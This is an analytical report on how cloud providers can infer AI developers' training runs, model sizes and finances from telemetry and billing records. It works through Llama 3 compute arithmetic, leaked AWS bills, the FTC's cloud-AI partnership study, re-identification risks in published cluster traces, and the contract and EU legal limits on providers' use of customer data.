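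The utility sees much less than the provider, though. Power supplies smooth out rapid changes, and the fastest ramp for a whole facility is roughly 50 milliseconds, according to the review. That is far too slow to distinguish a model's layers but fast enough to show each training step. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes a second, faster fluctuation of 5 to 30 Hz during the high-power part of some cycles, but the utility would clearly see only the slower end of that range.

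Some oscillations are unrelated to the model. Dominion also recorded one at 14.7 to 14.8 Hz that lasted about two hours, and the facility's owner traced it to the backup power units. If several customers train in the same building, their cycles overlap, and the utility can't tell which cycles belong to which customer without more information.

Operators are also removing the power swings, because swings at the wrong frequency can damage generators. Choukse and colleagues tested software that gives a GPU extra calculations whenever its power falls, as well as a feature of NVIDIA's GB200 that keeps power above a set floor. In a simulation with the floor at 90% of rated power, the feature raised energy use by 10.5%. The team also proposes putting batteries in each rack. A software method in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) completely removed the swings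 caused by training on a region-scale cluster. With rack batteries, the swings no longer appear in the power drawn from the grid, but each GPU's own power sensor still records them. Extra calculations flatten the GPU's reading too, so the provider must rely on other signals such as network traffic.

### Estimating the size of a run

An observer who knows which chips took part in a run, and for how long, can calculate the run's size with the earlier formula for a customer's compute budget (chips × time × peak speed × achieved fraction of peak).

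For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token, the developer's side of the calculation is:

*computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

Llama 3 405B can be used to check both formulas, because Meta published the inputs to each. The model trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the second formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the same total that Meta reports. For the first formula, Meta's model card, as reproduced by NVIDIA, lists 30.84 million H100-hours. The H100's peak speed in the 16-bit format is 989 trillion operations a second, and Meta achieved 38% to 43% of that. At 41%, the formula gives 4.5 × 10^25 operations, about 18% too high. Meta also reports that useful training took up a little over 90% of the elapsed time. Multiplying by 0.9 lowers the estimate to 4.1 × 10^25, within 7% of the reported total.

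A provider would not know the achieved fraction so precisely. If it guessed 30% to 50%, its estimate would lie between 3.3 and 5.5 × 10^25 operations. It could still conclude that the run stayed below 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in the rescinded US order.

The 54 days often quoted as the length of this run were only part of it. Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions* describes a 54-day training run, but Meta calls it a "54-day snapshot period of pre-training". The arithmetic confirms this. In 54 days, 16,384 chips provide 21.2 million chip-hours, or 69% of the published total. To complete 3.8 × 10^25 operations in that time, each chip would have needed to average 497 trillion operations a second, even with no interruptions, and the highest speed Meta reports is 430 trillion. If all 30.84 million hours went into the main run,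 it would have lasted 78 days on 16,384 chips, and longer if Meta used fewer chips for part of it.

The smaller Llama models give reason for caution about the achieved fraction. Meta trained each on about 15 trillion tokens, and the model card also lists their chip-hours.

| Model | H100-hours | 6 × parameters × tokens | Implied fraction of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.46 million | 7.2 × 10^23 | 14% |
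| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.0 million | 6.3 × 10^24 | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million | 3.8 × 10^25 | 35% |

An observer who assumed 41% for the 8-billion-parameter model would overestimate its computation by a factor of three. Training the smaller models may have used the chips less efficiently, or the hours for those models may include more than one long run. Either way, the fractions varied widely within one company using one type of chip.

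Other errors come from the formulas. NVIDIA's benchmarking notes give the work for one 8,192-token sequence on Llama 3.1 405B as 2.17 × 10^16 operations. Six times parameters times tokens gives 1.99 × 10^16, about 8% less, probably because the rule leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention heads. Those comparisons grow with sequence length, so the gap is wider for training on long documents. Assuming the wrong numerical precision could cause a larger error, a factor of two, because the H100's peak speed is twice as high in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one.

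Some developers save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them during the backward pass. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) cites a formula for training time with a factor of eight instead of six, which fits this practice. A hardware counter would include the repeated operations, so dividing its total by six would overestimate the product of parameters and tokens by a third.

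Treating all of a customer's chip-hours as one run can greatly overstate the run's size. For Olmo 3, the final run used only 17.8% of the GPU-hours for training-related work, and experiments used the rest. Including the hours spent on synthetic data, the final run's share was about 11%, so an estimate from the account total would have been roughly nine times the actual figure. This error is easy to make from a bill alone. Traces help to avoid it because they show which chips worked in step and for how long.

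### Why total computation doesn't give the model's size

Even a perfect figure for total computation fixes only the product of parameters and tokens. All of the following dense models would need about 3.8 × 10^25 operations:

| Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|
| 70 billion | 90 trillion |
| 200 billion | 32 trillion |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 6.3 trillion |

An observer might choose among the possible model sizes by assuming that the developer used its computation as efficiently as possible. Researchers use scaling laws, formulas fitted to many small training runs, to find the model size that gives the best result for a fixed amount of computation. The guess works well here because Meta used its scaling law to choose the model's size. The law recommended 402 billion parameters for this budget, within 1% of the size Meta chose.

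The guess is far too large for the smaller models, which Meta deliberately trained for much longer than its scaling law recommends because a small model is cheaper to serve. Meta's law, scaled down to the 7.2 × 10^23 operations used to train the 8-billion-parameter model, would suggest about 60 billion parameters. A developer that expects heavy use has a strong reason to do the same, so the guess is likely to be too large for many commercial models.

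Counting training steps doesn't solve the problem either. Meta's batch sizes imply about 1.15 million steps, which an observer could count in a complete power trace. Dividing total computation by the number of steps gives the computation per step, but this is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens per batch, and the observer knows neither number.

Separating the parameter count from the token count requires a second measurement that depends on only one of them. Gradient traffic is a good candidate because its volume depends on the parameter count and not on the number of tokens. If the network records indicate 405 billion parameters, dividing the run's 3.8 × 10^25 operations by 6 × 405 billion gives 15.6 trillion tokens. Checkpoint size also grows in proportion to the parameter count, but the observer has to know how many bytes the developer saves for each parameter.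 The volume of training data that the job reads from storage gives a rough token count, provided the job reads each file once and the observer knows the format.

An error in the second measurement also makes the estimate of the other unknown wrong. Meta combined Llama 3's gradients as 4-byte numbers and split them among the chips, which then collected the updated parameters. If the parameters were sent as 2-byte numbers, the traffic was 1.5 times that of an ordinary exchange of 2-byte gradients. An observer who assumed the ordinary exchange would estimate about 608 billion parameters and, after dividing, 10.4 trillion tokens.

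In a mixture-of-experts model, computation depends on the parameters that each token uses, so an observer who knows the total computation and the correct token count can still underestimate the model's size. Choukse and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion per token. The observer would calculate 37 billion and would need the memory or checkpoint size to discover the other 634 billion.

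## What usage and billing records reveal about a business

A tenant's usage can also reveal facts about its customers, plans and finances. Monthly totals of chip-hours and dollars are often enough to infer these facts, without per-second readings. More people, including account managers and accountants, see a company's bills than see its telemetry.

### From usage to business facts

The number of chips that serve a model to users is a rough guide to demand, because every request takes computation. If a service grows from 2,000 chips to 3,000 in three months, its users are probably sending about 50% more requests. This estimate can be too low, since developers keep improving their serving software. If new software handles 30% more tokens per chip, the 3,000 chips can do the work that 3,900 would have done before, and demand has almost doubled. A developer that runs out of chips may also ration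 access, so its load stops growing even if demand continues to rise.

A large reservation can reveal a training run before it starts. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, committed more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity from Amazon, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). The deal covered both training and running Claude, so a competitor could learn the scale of Anthropic's plans but not the date of the next training run. Amazon knows more because it handles the individual orders. An order for thousands of connected chips in one building for three months suggests training, while orders for small groups of chips in several regions suggest running a model for users.

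Location is weaker evidence. A developer that starts renting chips in a new country may want to be close to new users or to satisfy customers who need their data to stay there, or it may have gone where chips were available. If the load rises and falls with the local working day, market entry is the more likely explanation.

Comparing a tenant's spending with its revenue gives a rough idea of its margins. A cloud provider knows what the tenant spends with it, and may know much of the tenant's revenue, because the large cloud providers also sell other developers' models. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026).

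### The leaked AWS bills

Ed Zitron's October 2025 newsletter article *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services* lists Anthropic's monthly payments to AWS from January 2024 to September 2025, based on unnamed sources with direct knowledge of the billing. The figures are cash payments after discounts and credits, and they cover every AWS product, including storage and databases. They total $1.36 billion for 2024 and $2.66 billion for the first nine months of 2025.

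The revenue column below shows Zitron's estimates, mostly annual rates from press reports divided by 12. Dividing each bill by the number of days in the month makes the months easier to compare.

| 2025 | AWS bill | Bill per day | Change in daily bill | Estimated revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | $188.5 million | $6.1 million | – | $73–83 million |
| February | $181.2 million | $6.5 million | +6% | $116 million |
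| March | $240.3 million | $7.8 million | +20% | $166 million |
| April | $221.6 million | $7.4 million | −5% | $204 million |
| May | $286.7 million | $9.2 million | +25% | $250 million |
| June | $321.4 million | $10.7 million | +16% | $333 million |
| July | $323.2 million | $10.4 million | −3% | $416 million |
| August | $383.7 million | $12.4 million | +19% | $416 million |
| September | $518.9 million | $17.3 million | +40% | $583 million |

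The bill rose by $65.1 million from April to May, and Anthropic released Claude 4 on May 22. Zitron thinks the likely causes were the final training of the new models and testing of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The increase could also have other causes. May's extra day accounts for about $7 million. Zitron estimates that revenue grew by $46 million that month, so some of the increase probably came from serving more users. New chips may also have become available. Training has to end before a model is released, so Anthropic probably did part of Claude 4's training in April, but the daily bill went down that month.

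Rises in spending are easy to match to releases because Zitron mentions releases in February, May, August and September, so every month in the table is within a month of one. Zitron links the increase in March to a release on February 24, and part of the increase in September to training for a model released on September 29, so the spending followed the release in one case and preceded it in the other. Zitron thinks heavy use by subscribers is a more likely cause of the September increase than training. AWS could check these explanations against how the chips' power draw varied over time, but the bills don't include that data.

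An outsider can't reliably convert the bill into a number of chips either, whereas AWS knows both the price and the number of chips. If Anthropic spent all of May's bill on accelerators, it would have paid for about 193,000 chips running all month at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, or half as many at $4.

The bill from a single supplier can make a business look more profitable than it is. Zitron also obtained the AWS bills of Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool and was Anthropic's largest customer. Cursor paid AWS $6.2 million in May 2025, about 15% of its estimated monthly revenue of $41.6 million, but it bought most of its computing directly from Anthropic and other model developers. Zitron cites an investor's remark that Cursor was spending all its revenue on Anthropic.

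Cursor's AWS bill then doubled to $12.7 million in June, shortly after Anthropic introduced a new pricing scheme. Zitron blames the scheme but acknowledges two other possible causes, which the bill alone doesn't rule out: the new Claude models may have needed more computation, or Cursor may have moved users to models it ran through AWS.

### Comparison with Anthropic's filing

Anthropic's filing to go public in October 2026 allows a partial check of the leaked AWS bills. Citing the filing, Zinner (2026) reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. The leaked bills for those six months total $1.44 billion, or 1.25 times Zitron's revenue estimate of about $1.15 billion. If that estimate is right, Anthropic spent about $2.3 billion on compute and infrastructure, which leaves almost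 $0.9 billion for Google Cloud and other suppliers. That remainder is about 60% of the AWS total, and Zitron had guessed that the Google Cloud bill was at least half the size of the AWS bill.

The leak and the filing are therefore compatible, but the comparison relies on Zitron's revenue estimate and mixes cash payments with accounting costs. Apart from that difference, the two would conflict only if Anthropic's half-year revenue was below about $0.72 billion, because the AWS bills alone would then be more than twice the revenue.

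The $600 million that Zitron assumed for 2024 revenue, the top of a range reported in the press, looks less accurate. According to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold in 2025, which would mean $7.2 billion that year if the assumption was right. But Zitron's monthly estimates add up to only $2.6 billion by September, and revenue was running at about $9 billion a year in the last quarter, so the total for 2025 was probably below $5 billion. That would put 2024 revenue at about $400 million and that year's AWS bills at more than three times revenue, rather than the 2.26 times Zitron calculated.

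Zitron was less accurate about the future, arguing that Anthropic's AWS costs rose almost in line with its revenue and that it couldn't become profitable without sharply higher prices. According to Zinner, compute and infrastructure costs had fallen to 55% of revenue by the first half of 2026, when revenue reached $16.3 billion. According to the filing, this share fell because revenue grew faster than the cost of capacity that Anthropic had committed to in advance. The leaked bills had already fallen from 227% of estimated revenue in January 2025 to 89% in September. But a bill doesn't separate fixed commitments from costs that grow with use, and margins depend heavily on the balance between them.

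Bills from one provider also omit most of a large developer's costs. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) puts the company's operating loss for 2025 at more than $8 billion. With revenue just under $5 billion, its costs would have been about $13 billion. If Anthropic had kept paying AWS at September's rate for the rest of the year, its AWS bills for 2025 would have totaled about $4.2 billion, or a third of those costs.

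A projection for OpenAI was more accurate. In 2026 Zitron's newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, used leaked billing data and public figures to estimate that OpenAI had spent more than $18 billion on Microsoft's services in 2025. Zitron also made OpenAI's accounts public, and the *Financial Times* verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that close to half of the $34 billion in costs, or just under $17 billion, went to Microsoft. The estimate was therefore perhaps 10% too high, though the payments may have included more than computing. The newsletter's figures still need care, because it gives OpenAI's spending on inference in the last quarter of 2024 as $2.075 billion in one place and $1.467 billion in another.

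Under newer contracts, bills track usage less closely. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, about $276 billion in total, even if it leaves the capacity unused. If its spending with Google or Amazon falls below the minimum, it generally has to pay the difference. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that these commitments could reduce its margins if demand slows. Payments might then stay level while the chips sat idle, and only the telemetry would show the fall in demand.

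Anthropic's minimum spending commitment to Amazon averages about $11 billion a year until 2036, while its Amazon bill for September 2025 was equivalent to $6.2 billion a year. Anthropic evidently planned to keep using much more of Amazon's capacity than it had in 2025.

### What the FTC found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, has studied what cloud providers learn about AI developers. In January 2024 it ordered five companies to supply information on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

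At least one provider could see how many customers its partner's API had. An API is the interface through which other companies' software uses a model. The provider also saw weekly revenue trends and updates on customers. At least one partnership contract required the developer to share financial and performance information, and one company described such financial information as "very sensitive". An internal document called a partnership a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". The provider expected that knowledge to help it compete in chips, networks and data centres.

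Much of this information came through the partnerships and would not have been available to an ordinary provider. The FTC's staff explain in a footnote on model sales that a provider can see a developer's sales on the provider's own platform because it handles the billing, but might learn about sales on a rival's platform only through a partnership.

| Information | Provider with a partnership | Provider without one |
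|---|---|---|
| Customer counts for the developer's own API | Yes, in at least one case | No |
| Weekly revenue trends | Yes, in at least one case | No |
| Sales through a rival's cloud | If the developer shares them | No |
| Future infrastructure needs | Yes, from joint planning | Only from orders and reservations |
| Sales through the provider's own cloud | Yes | Yes |
| The developer's spending, chips and regions | Yes, for its own cloud | Yes, for its own cloud |

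A cloud provider can learn a lot about model developers from its own platform, even without partnering with them. The FTC's staff note that a provider may have usage data for any developer on its platform, and Microsoft said in 2024 that it offered nearly 1,700 models to its cloud customers. At least one provider measured how often customers chose its own models over other developers' models and used the results in business decisions. This is the study's most direct evidence that usage records affect a provider's strategy in a market where it competes with its customers.

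FTC staff didn't determine whether providers had copied successful models or avoided markets where another developer was already strong. In a blog post released with the study, the FTC also listed as an open question how providers share information between their cloud, investment and AI teams. The study doesn't assess whether any company broke the law, and access to information doesn't prove misuse. A developer could avoid part of the problem by running its own machines. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic has plans for its own data centres.

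The five commissioners voted unanimously to let the staff publish the study, but they disagreed about its conclusions. FTC chair Lina Khan said in the agency's press release that the partnerships can "reveal sensitive information that can undermine fair competition". In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson approved the publication but dissented from Section 5, which covers possible effects. He argued that a quick study of three partnerships couldn't support broad conclusions, and advised readers to skip the section or read it "with tremendous skepticism". In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025), Holyoak shared these concerns but valued the study for its detail on how the partnerships work.

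The dissent does not undermine most of the evidence described here. The customer counts, weekly revenue trends and "crystal ball" remark are in Section 4, to which neither commissioner objected. The provider's comparison of model usage is in Section 5, but the staff took it from company documents, so it is more reliable than their speculation about future effects. Ferguson became the FTC's chair a few days later. The law firm Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (August 2025) still described the study's significance under the new administration as uncertain.

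Microsoft had defended such partnerships when the inquiry opened. Its vice president Rima Alaily told Fortune (2024) that partnerships between independent companies promote competition and speed up innovation. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that partnerships let companies compete with rivals that build everything themselves. Even if both are right, it remains unclear how a provider should treat what it learns from a customer's usage.

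### Naming a tenant in a record without names

Removing the customer's name from a record protects a small tenant much better than a large one. Few companies rent tens of thousands of chips, so the size, place and timing of a job may fit only one of them. The expected number of matching tenants is roughly:

*matches = all tenants × share of that size × share in that region × share starting at that time*

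Suppose a provider has 10,000 AI customers, and 20 of them rent more than 10,000 chips each. If a fifth of customers use a given region and a tenth started a new job in a given week, the expected number of large customers that match both clues is 0.4 (10,000 × 0.002 × 0.2 × 0.1). A record with those features therefore probably has only one possible owner. If 5,000 customers rent a single server each, the same clues leave about 100 candidates. The calculation treats the clues as independent, so it somewhat overstates how much they narrow the choice. Large customers tend to gather in the few regions with enough chips, so knowing the region rules out fewer of them.

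Research on other kinds of records shows that a few data points may be enough to single out a customer. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues studied the phone locations of 1.5 million people, recorded hourly to the nearest antenna. Four points of place and time were enough to single out 95% of them. A cloud provider has far fewer large tenants than that, so an observer should need less information to single one out. But to name that tenant, the observer also needs outside information about it.

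AI developers often publish that information themselves. An anonymous log of a 16,384-chip job with more than eight interruptions a day would be easy to match to Meta's paper on Llama 3. Suppliers can also reveal a tenant's identity. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* notes that SpaceX, the parent company of one of Anthropic's suppliers, was the first to disclose Anthropic's computing contract, worth a reported $1.25 billion a month, in its own filing.

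Aggregate records can reveal a single customer's usage. Where's Your Ed At describes Project Rainier, an Amazon data centre, as dedicated entirely to Anthropic. If so, the building's total power use indicates Anthropic's usage there. The newsletter also estimates that Anthropic supplies about 80% of Amazon's AI revenue, assuming that Anthropic's AWS spending had roughly doubled since September 2025. That assumption is rough, but combining one tenant's usage with that of others does little to hide it if that tenant accounts for most of the total.

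The FTC's study has a similar weakness. Its staff blacked out names and combined some of the findings, but the study covered only three partnerships. A reader guessing at random which partnership an anonymous statement refers to would be right a third of the time, and public information about each deal could improve the odds.

### Publishing cluster traces

Operators sometimes publish usage logs so that outside researchers can study problems such as scheduling. In *Obfuscatory Obscanturism* (2012), Reiss, Wilkes and Hellerstein explain how Google prepared a month-long log from a cluster of about 11,000 machines. They cite the Netflix Prize as a warning. Netflix had released film ratings without its customers' names, and researchers identified some of the customers by comparing the ratings with public reviews.

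Reiss and colleagues call their method systematic obfuscation. Google transformed sensitive values consistently, so researchers could still see how the values related to one another. It replaced user and job names with coded strings that outsiders can't reverse without a secret key, expressed processor and memory capacity as fractions of the largest machine's, and counted time from near the start of the log.

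Each step taken to disguise the data still leaves some information exposed. The same user always has the same code, so an observer can collect clues about that user over the whole month. The fractions hide the true capacities only until someone learns one of them. An outsider who learns that a machine listed at 0.5 has 64 GB of memory can work out that the largest machine has 128 GB, and then calculate every other memory figure. Daily peaks in activity can also indicate the local time.

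Google's log covered jobs on its own cluster, so Google was mainly protecting its own business. A log of tenants' AI jobs would be harder to disguise, because accelerators usually come in servers of eight and job sizes vary widely. Suppose an operator lists each job's size as a fraction of the largest, and many of the smallest jobs have the value 0.000488. If those jobs each use one eight-chip server, the largest uses about 16,400 chips, and few companies could be the customer running it. If the log also includes power and memory readings, someone might be able to identify a published model using the methods tested by Tang et al. and Chaudhuri et al., even if the operator had replaced the model's name with a code.

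Operators could publish artificial logs instead. In *Using GANs for Sharing Networked Time Series Data*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2020) trained a program to generate records that resemble real ones, and tested it on data that included Google's cluster log. The generated records were up to 43% more faithful to the originals than those from earlier methods, but the researchers state that they did not solve the privacy problem. A generator can reproduce parts of its training data, and the formal privacy protections the researchers examined made the records less realistic. An operator could also leave out its largest tenants, who are the easiest to identify, but the log would then lack the jobs that use the most chip-hours.

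## Contracts and laws on the use of customers' telemetry

A provider can study its usage records even if it publishes none of them. Its contract with the customer sets the first limits on what it may do with the results. Standard cloud contracts protect a customer's content (its code, data and models) fairly strictly, but set much looser limits on data from running the service, including telemetry and billing records. The largest customers negotiate their own contracts and rarely publish them, so the standard terms show only what a customer gets without negotiating.

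### The terms of the three largest clouds

AWS makes the clearest promise. In its May 2026 Service Terms, it agrees not to use a customer's content or "Individualized Usage Data" to compete with the customer's products and services (AWS, 2026). Individualized Usage Data means data about the use of AWS that is specific to one customer's account. A chart of one developer's chip-hours would qualify, so AWS could not use it to plan a rival model.

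AWS's promise not to use customers' data to compete with them has gaps. AWS may use information about how customers use its services to improve those services, including AI models that compete with some customers' own. The promise should still apply to data tied to an account, but it doesn't cover totals across many customers, and one customer can account for most of a total. The promise also covers only competition, so AWS could consult a customer's records before negotiating a price with it or investing in its rival. Finally, "we" in the contract means the AWS company that signed it, and other clauses mention that company's affiliates separately, so it is unclear whether the promise binds the rest of Amazon.

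In its Customer Agreement of June 2026, AWS (2026) defines content as whatever the customer uploads and any results the customer computes from it, which would include a trained model's parameters. AWS may use content only to provide or maintain its services or to comply with the law. Power traces and the labels that customers attach to their machines are not content under this definition, so if a customer names a cluster after an unreleased model, these limits do not cover the name. AWS can change the agreement by posting a new version on its website. It has since issued an August edition, and ConductAtlas' *Provision record* shows that AWS still acquires no general rights to content.

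Microsoft lists permitted purposes instead. Under the April 2025 edition of its data protection addendum (Microsoft, 2025), it may not use customer data for advertising, or for market research aimed at creating new products, unless the customer asks it to. But it may turn usage logs into aggregated statistics for billing, forecasting, capacity planning and "product strategy", as long as it doesn't look at the content. These provisions don't include a promise not to compete, so a Microsoft manager could learn from the statistics that demand for a certain kind of AI service is growing and decide to launch one.

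Microsoft has revised the addendum since then, so the wording may have changed. Microsoft (2026) lists a November 2026 edition as the latest. According to PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days*, a May 2026 revision gave customers less notice before a new subcontractor for AI functions handles their data. In a summary for customers, Microsoft states that it doesn't use their data for market research, but it doesn't mention product strategy.

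The April 2026 edition of Google Cloud's *Cloud Privacy Notice* covers "Service Data", which includes bills, settings and usage metrics. Google may use this data to run and improve its cloud and other services that customers request, to recommend products, and to analyse its business. It may also combine the data with information from its other products. It keeps most types for up to 180 days, which is probably longer than Meta's main Llama 3 training run lasted. The notice contains no promise not to compete. According to ConductAtlas, the latest change to the notice, in October 2026, added a section on Turkish law.

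Google defines service data as personal information, so its notice may not cover power readings from a company's chips, which often don't relate to any person. In that case, only the customer's contract would apply to them. Microsoft's *Understand data lifecycle* describes the personal data in Microsoft's equivalent of service data as mostly machine-generated numbers that can be linked to users. Privacy rules therefore give more protection to data about the employee who started a training run than to data about the run itself.

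| | AWS | Microsoft, April 2025 | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of content | To provide or maintain services, or comply with law | To provide services, and for statistics that don't require reading it | Under a separate agreement |
| Who may use service data | AWS | Microsoft and its subcontractors | Google staff, affiliates and contractors who need it |
| Purposes | Improving services, among others | Billing, forecasting, capacity planning, product strategy | Running and improving services, recommendations, business analysis |
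| Competing with the customer | Excluded for data tied to an account | Not expressly excluded, but no market research for new products | Not excluded |

### The EU Data Act and rented chips

Article 4(13) of the EU Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, suits telemetry better than any of these contracts. It covers connected products, such as cars and factory machines that collect data about their own use. A company that holds such data may use the non-personal part only under a contract with the product's user. Even then, it may not use the data to derive insights into the user's economic situation, assets or production methods, or into the user's activity in any other way that could undermine the user's commercial position.

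If the rule covered accelerators, it would restrict much of what a provider can infer. Margins estimated from chip-hours concern a developer's economic situation, and the layout of a training job is arguably a production method. The rule also applies to the inference itself, so the user wouldn't have to prove that the data holder launched a rival product.

Rented accelerators probably don't count as connected products, though. The Act's definition excludes anything whose primary function is to store, process or transmit data for someone other than the user. The user is whoever owns the product or has a temporary contractual right to use it. In an ordinary cloud service, the provider owns and operates the server, and the server's main function is to process other companies' data. When the Act's preamble describes data that the rules leave out, it gives the similar example of servers or cloud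 infrastructure that owners operate entirely for third parties.

A tenant that leases particular machines for a year has a better argument, because it could claim that the lease makes it the user. The machines would then be processing data for the user, and the exclusion wouldn't apply. A provider would answer that it still runs the machines and is selling a service.

The rule most plausibly covers a developer that buys its own servers in the EU. If that developer enrols them in NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA holds data from a product the developer owns, and Article 4 would probably limit what NVIDIA may infer from that data. But NVIDIA could object that servers answering the public's questions are used mainly to serve people other than the developer.

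The Act's separate chapters on cloud services restrict access by foreign governments and make it easier to change provider. They contain no equivalent of the ban on inference. Accordingly, the Data Act section of Microsoft's *Privacy & Security Terms* covers government requests and the export of customer data, but not telemetry.

### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act applies to "gatekeepers", large companies whose platforms other businesses depend on to reach customers. Article 6(2) forbids gatekeepers from using their business users' non-public data to compete with them. The ban also covers aggregated data and anything the gatekeeper can infer from the users' commercial activities, so it closes the largest gap in AWS's promise. According to the preamble, the ban applies to the whole company, not just the unit that competes with the users. The European Commission can fine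 a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

However, the ban covers only the platform services that the Commission has designated. In 2023, the Commission designated Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company as gatekeepers for services such as Amazon's marketplace, Windows and Google Search, but not for any cloud services. Its usual test requires 45 million monthly end users in the EU, which makes little sense for a service that sells mainly to businesses.

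In November 2025 the Commission opened two investigations into whether to designate AWS and Microsoft's Azure even though they don't meet the usual test. It aimed to finish them within about 12 months. A newly designated service has six months to comply, so a designation made on schedule would not take full effect until about May 2027. Neither investigation covers Google Cloud. A third investigation, planned to take about 18 months, concerns whether the Act's rules suit cloud services.

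### When a government holds the records

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computation and time used for training and the model's energy consumption, and to give this information to the EU's AI Office on request. The office can therefore get some of the facts that others must infer from telemetry directly from developers.

Article 78 of the Act requires authorities, and anyone else involved in applying it, to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must secure it, and must delete it once they no longer need it for the original purpose. They may share a developer's confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed confidentiality arrangements.

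The US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets and other confidential business information without legal authority, punishable by up to a year in prison. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, exempts confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information qualifies at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has assured the owner of privacy. Owners no longer have to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm.

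These protections are weaker when a provider reports on its customers. Heim and colleagues explain that Executive Order 14110 was also meant to make US cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. If someone requests such a report under the Freedom of Information Act, federal rules generally have the agency notify the provider, because the provider submitted it. The provider may have less reason than the customer to object to the report's release.

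Authorities can also demand records from a provider directly. AWS promises to tell customers about such demands where the law allows, but only when the demands concern content. Microsoft's promise also covers any data that its contract treats as the customer's confidential information, which could include telemetry. Microsoft also tries to send the authority to the customer first. Google Cloud shares service data when it believes in good faith that doing so is reasonably necessary to comply with a legal request.

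Information held under a duty of confidentiality can still be stolen. In 2016 hackers broke into the US Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system, and traders used stolen earnings reports to buy and sell shares before the reports were published. A register of large training runs would attract similar interest, because advance news of a model can also move share prices.

Authorities may also want to reuse records they collected for another purpose. A log kept for AI safety could help them enforce export controls or competition law. The EU's deletion duty limits such reuse. US agencies, by contrast, generally have to keep records for set periods, and the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act don't allow them to withhold information from Congress.

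### Can anyone enforce the rules?

Providers have good commercial reasons not to misuse telemetry, since the largest developers are worth billions of dollars to them and a provider caught spying on one would alarm the others. Google restricts service data to staff who need it and can discipline or dismiss those who break confidentiality. Independent auditors examine Microsoft's systems at least once a year where the relevant standard provides for audits, and Microsoft lists reports on Azure from November 2025. These measures make it unlikely that a provider would sell a customer's records or let thousands of employees browse them.

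They are less suited to stopping people with legitimate access from drawing inferences. The audits Microsoft lists cover security and the handling of personal data. An auditor can check who has permission to open a usage dashboard, but not what an executive concludes from it. Under Microsoft's 2025 addendum, a customer can commission its own audit if the standard reports don't meet its obligations under data protection law. That auditor may not examine systems unrelated to the customer's service, so it would normally be unable to see the plans of Microsoft's own AI teams. Concern for reputation deters misuse only if the misuse is likely to become known, and a tenant with a minimum spending commitment can't easily leave.

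A wronged customer would struggle to prove its case. It would see only the result, perhaps a rival product or a higher price, and the provider could attribute its decision to press reports or ordinary market research. Trade secret law helps only partly, because US federal law doesn't treat reverse engineering or other lawful acquisition as improper, and the provider collected its telemetry lawfully. The customer would have to show that the provider broke a duty to limit its use of the information. AWS's promise not to compete might create such a duty, but the confidentiality clause in its standard agreement, which binds only the customer, does not.

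A customer that wins might not recover much money either. AWS excludes liability for lost profits and caps damages at what the customer paid for the services in question over the previous 12 months. A start-up that spends $50,000 a month could recover at most $600,000. For a developer that spends billions, the exclusion of lost profits matters more than the cap, since lost profits are the main harm from a well-informed competitor. Neither limit applies to wilful misconduct if the customer's account is in the EU. Most disputes with US customers go to an arbitrator, who can at least order AWS to stop.

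Amazon's online marketplace is the closest precedent. Amazon had a policy against using individual sellers' data to develop its own brands, but in April 2020 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that employees had done so, sometimes through "aggregated" reports on products for which one seller made nearly all the sales. Amazon said that this would violate its policy and began an internal investigation. In 2022, without admitting wrongdoing, it gave the European Commission a binding commitment not to use sellers' non-public data in its competing retail business. The practice became public because former employees talked to journalists, not because sellers noticed it in their own accounts, and the Commission could demand internal data.

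The FTC's study of AI partnerships likewise depended on compulsory orders. Weber and Levesque explain in *Cloud service-AI partnerships* that the agency can issue these orders even without a specific law-enforcement purpose. The published version of the study left out company names, so a developer reading it could not be sure whether its own records were involved.

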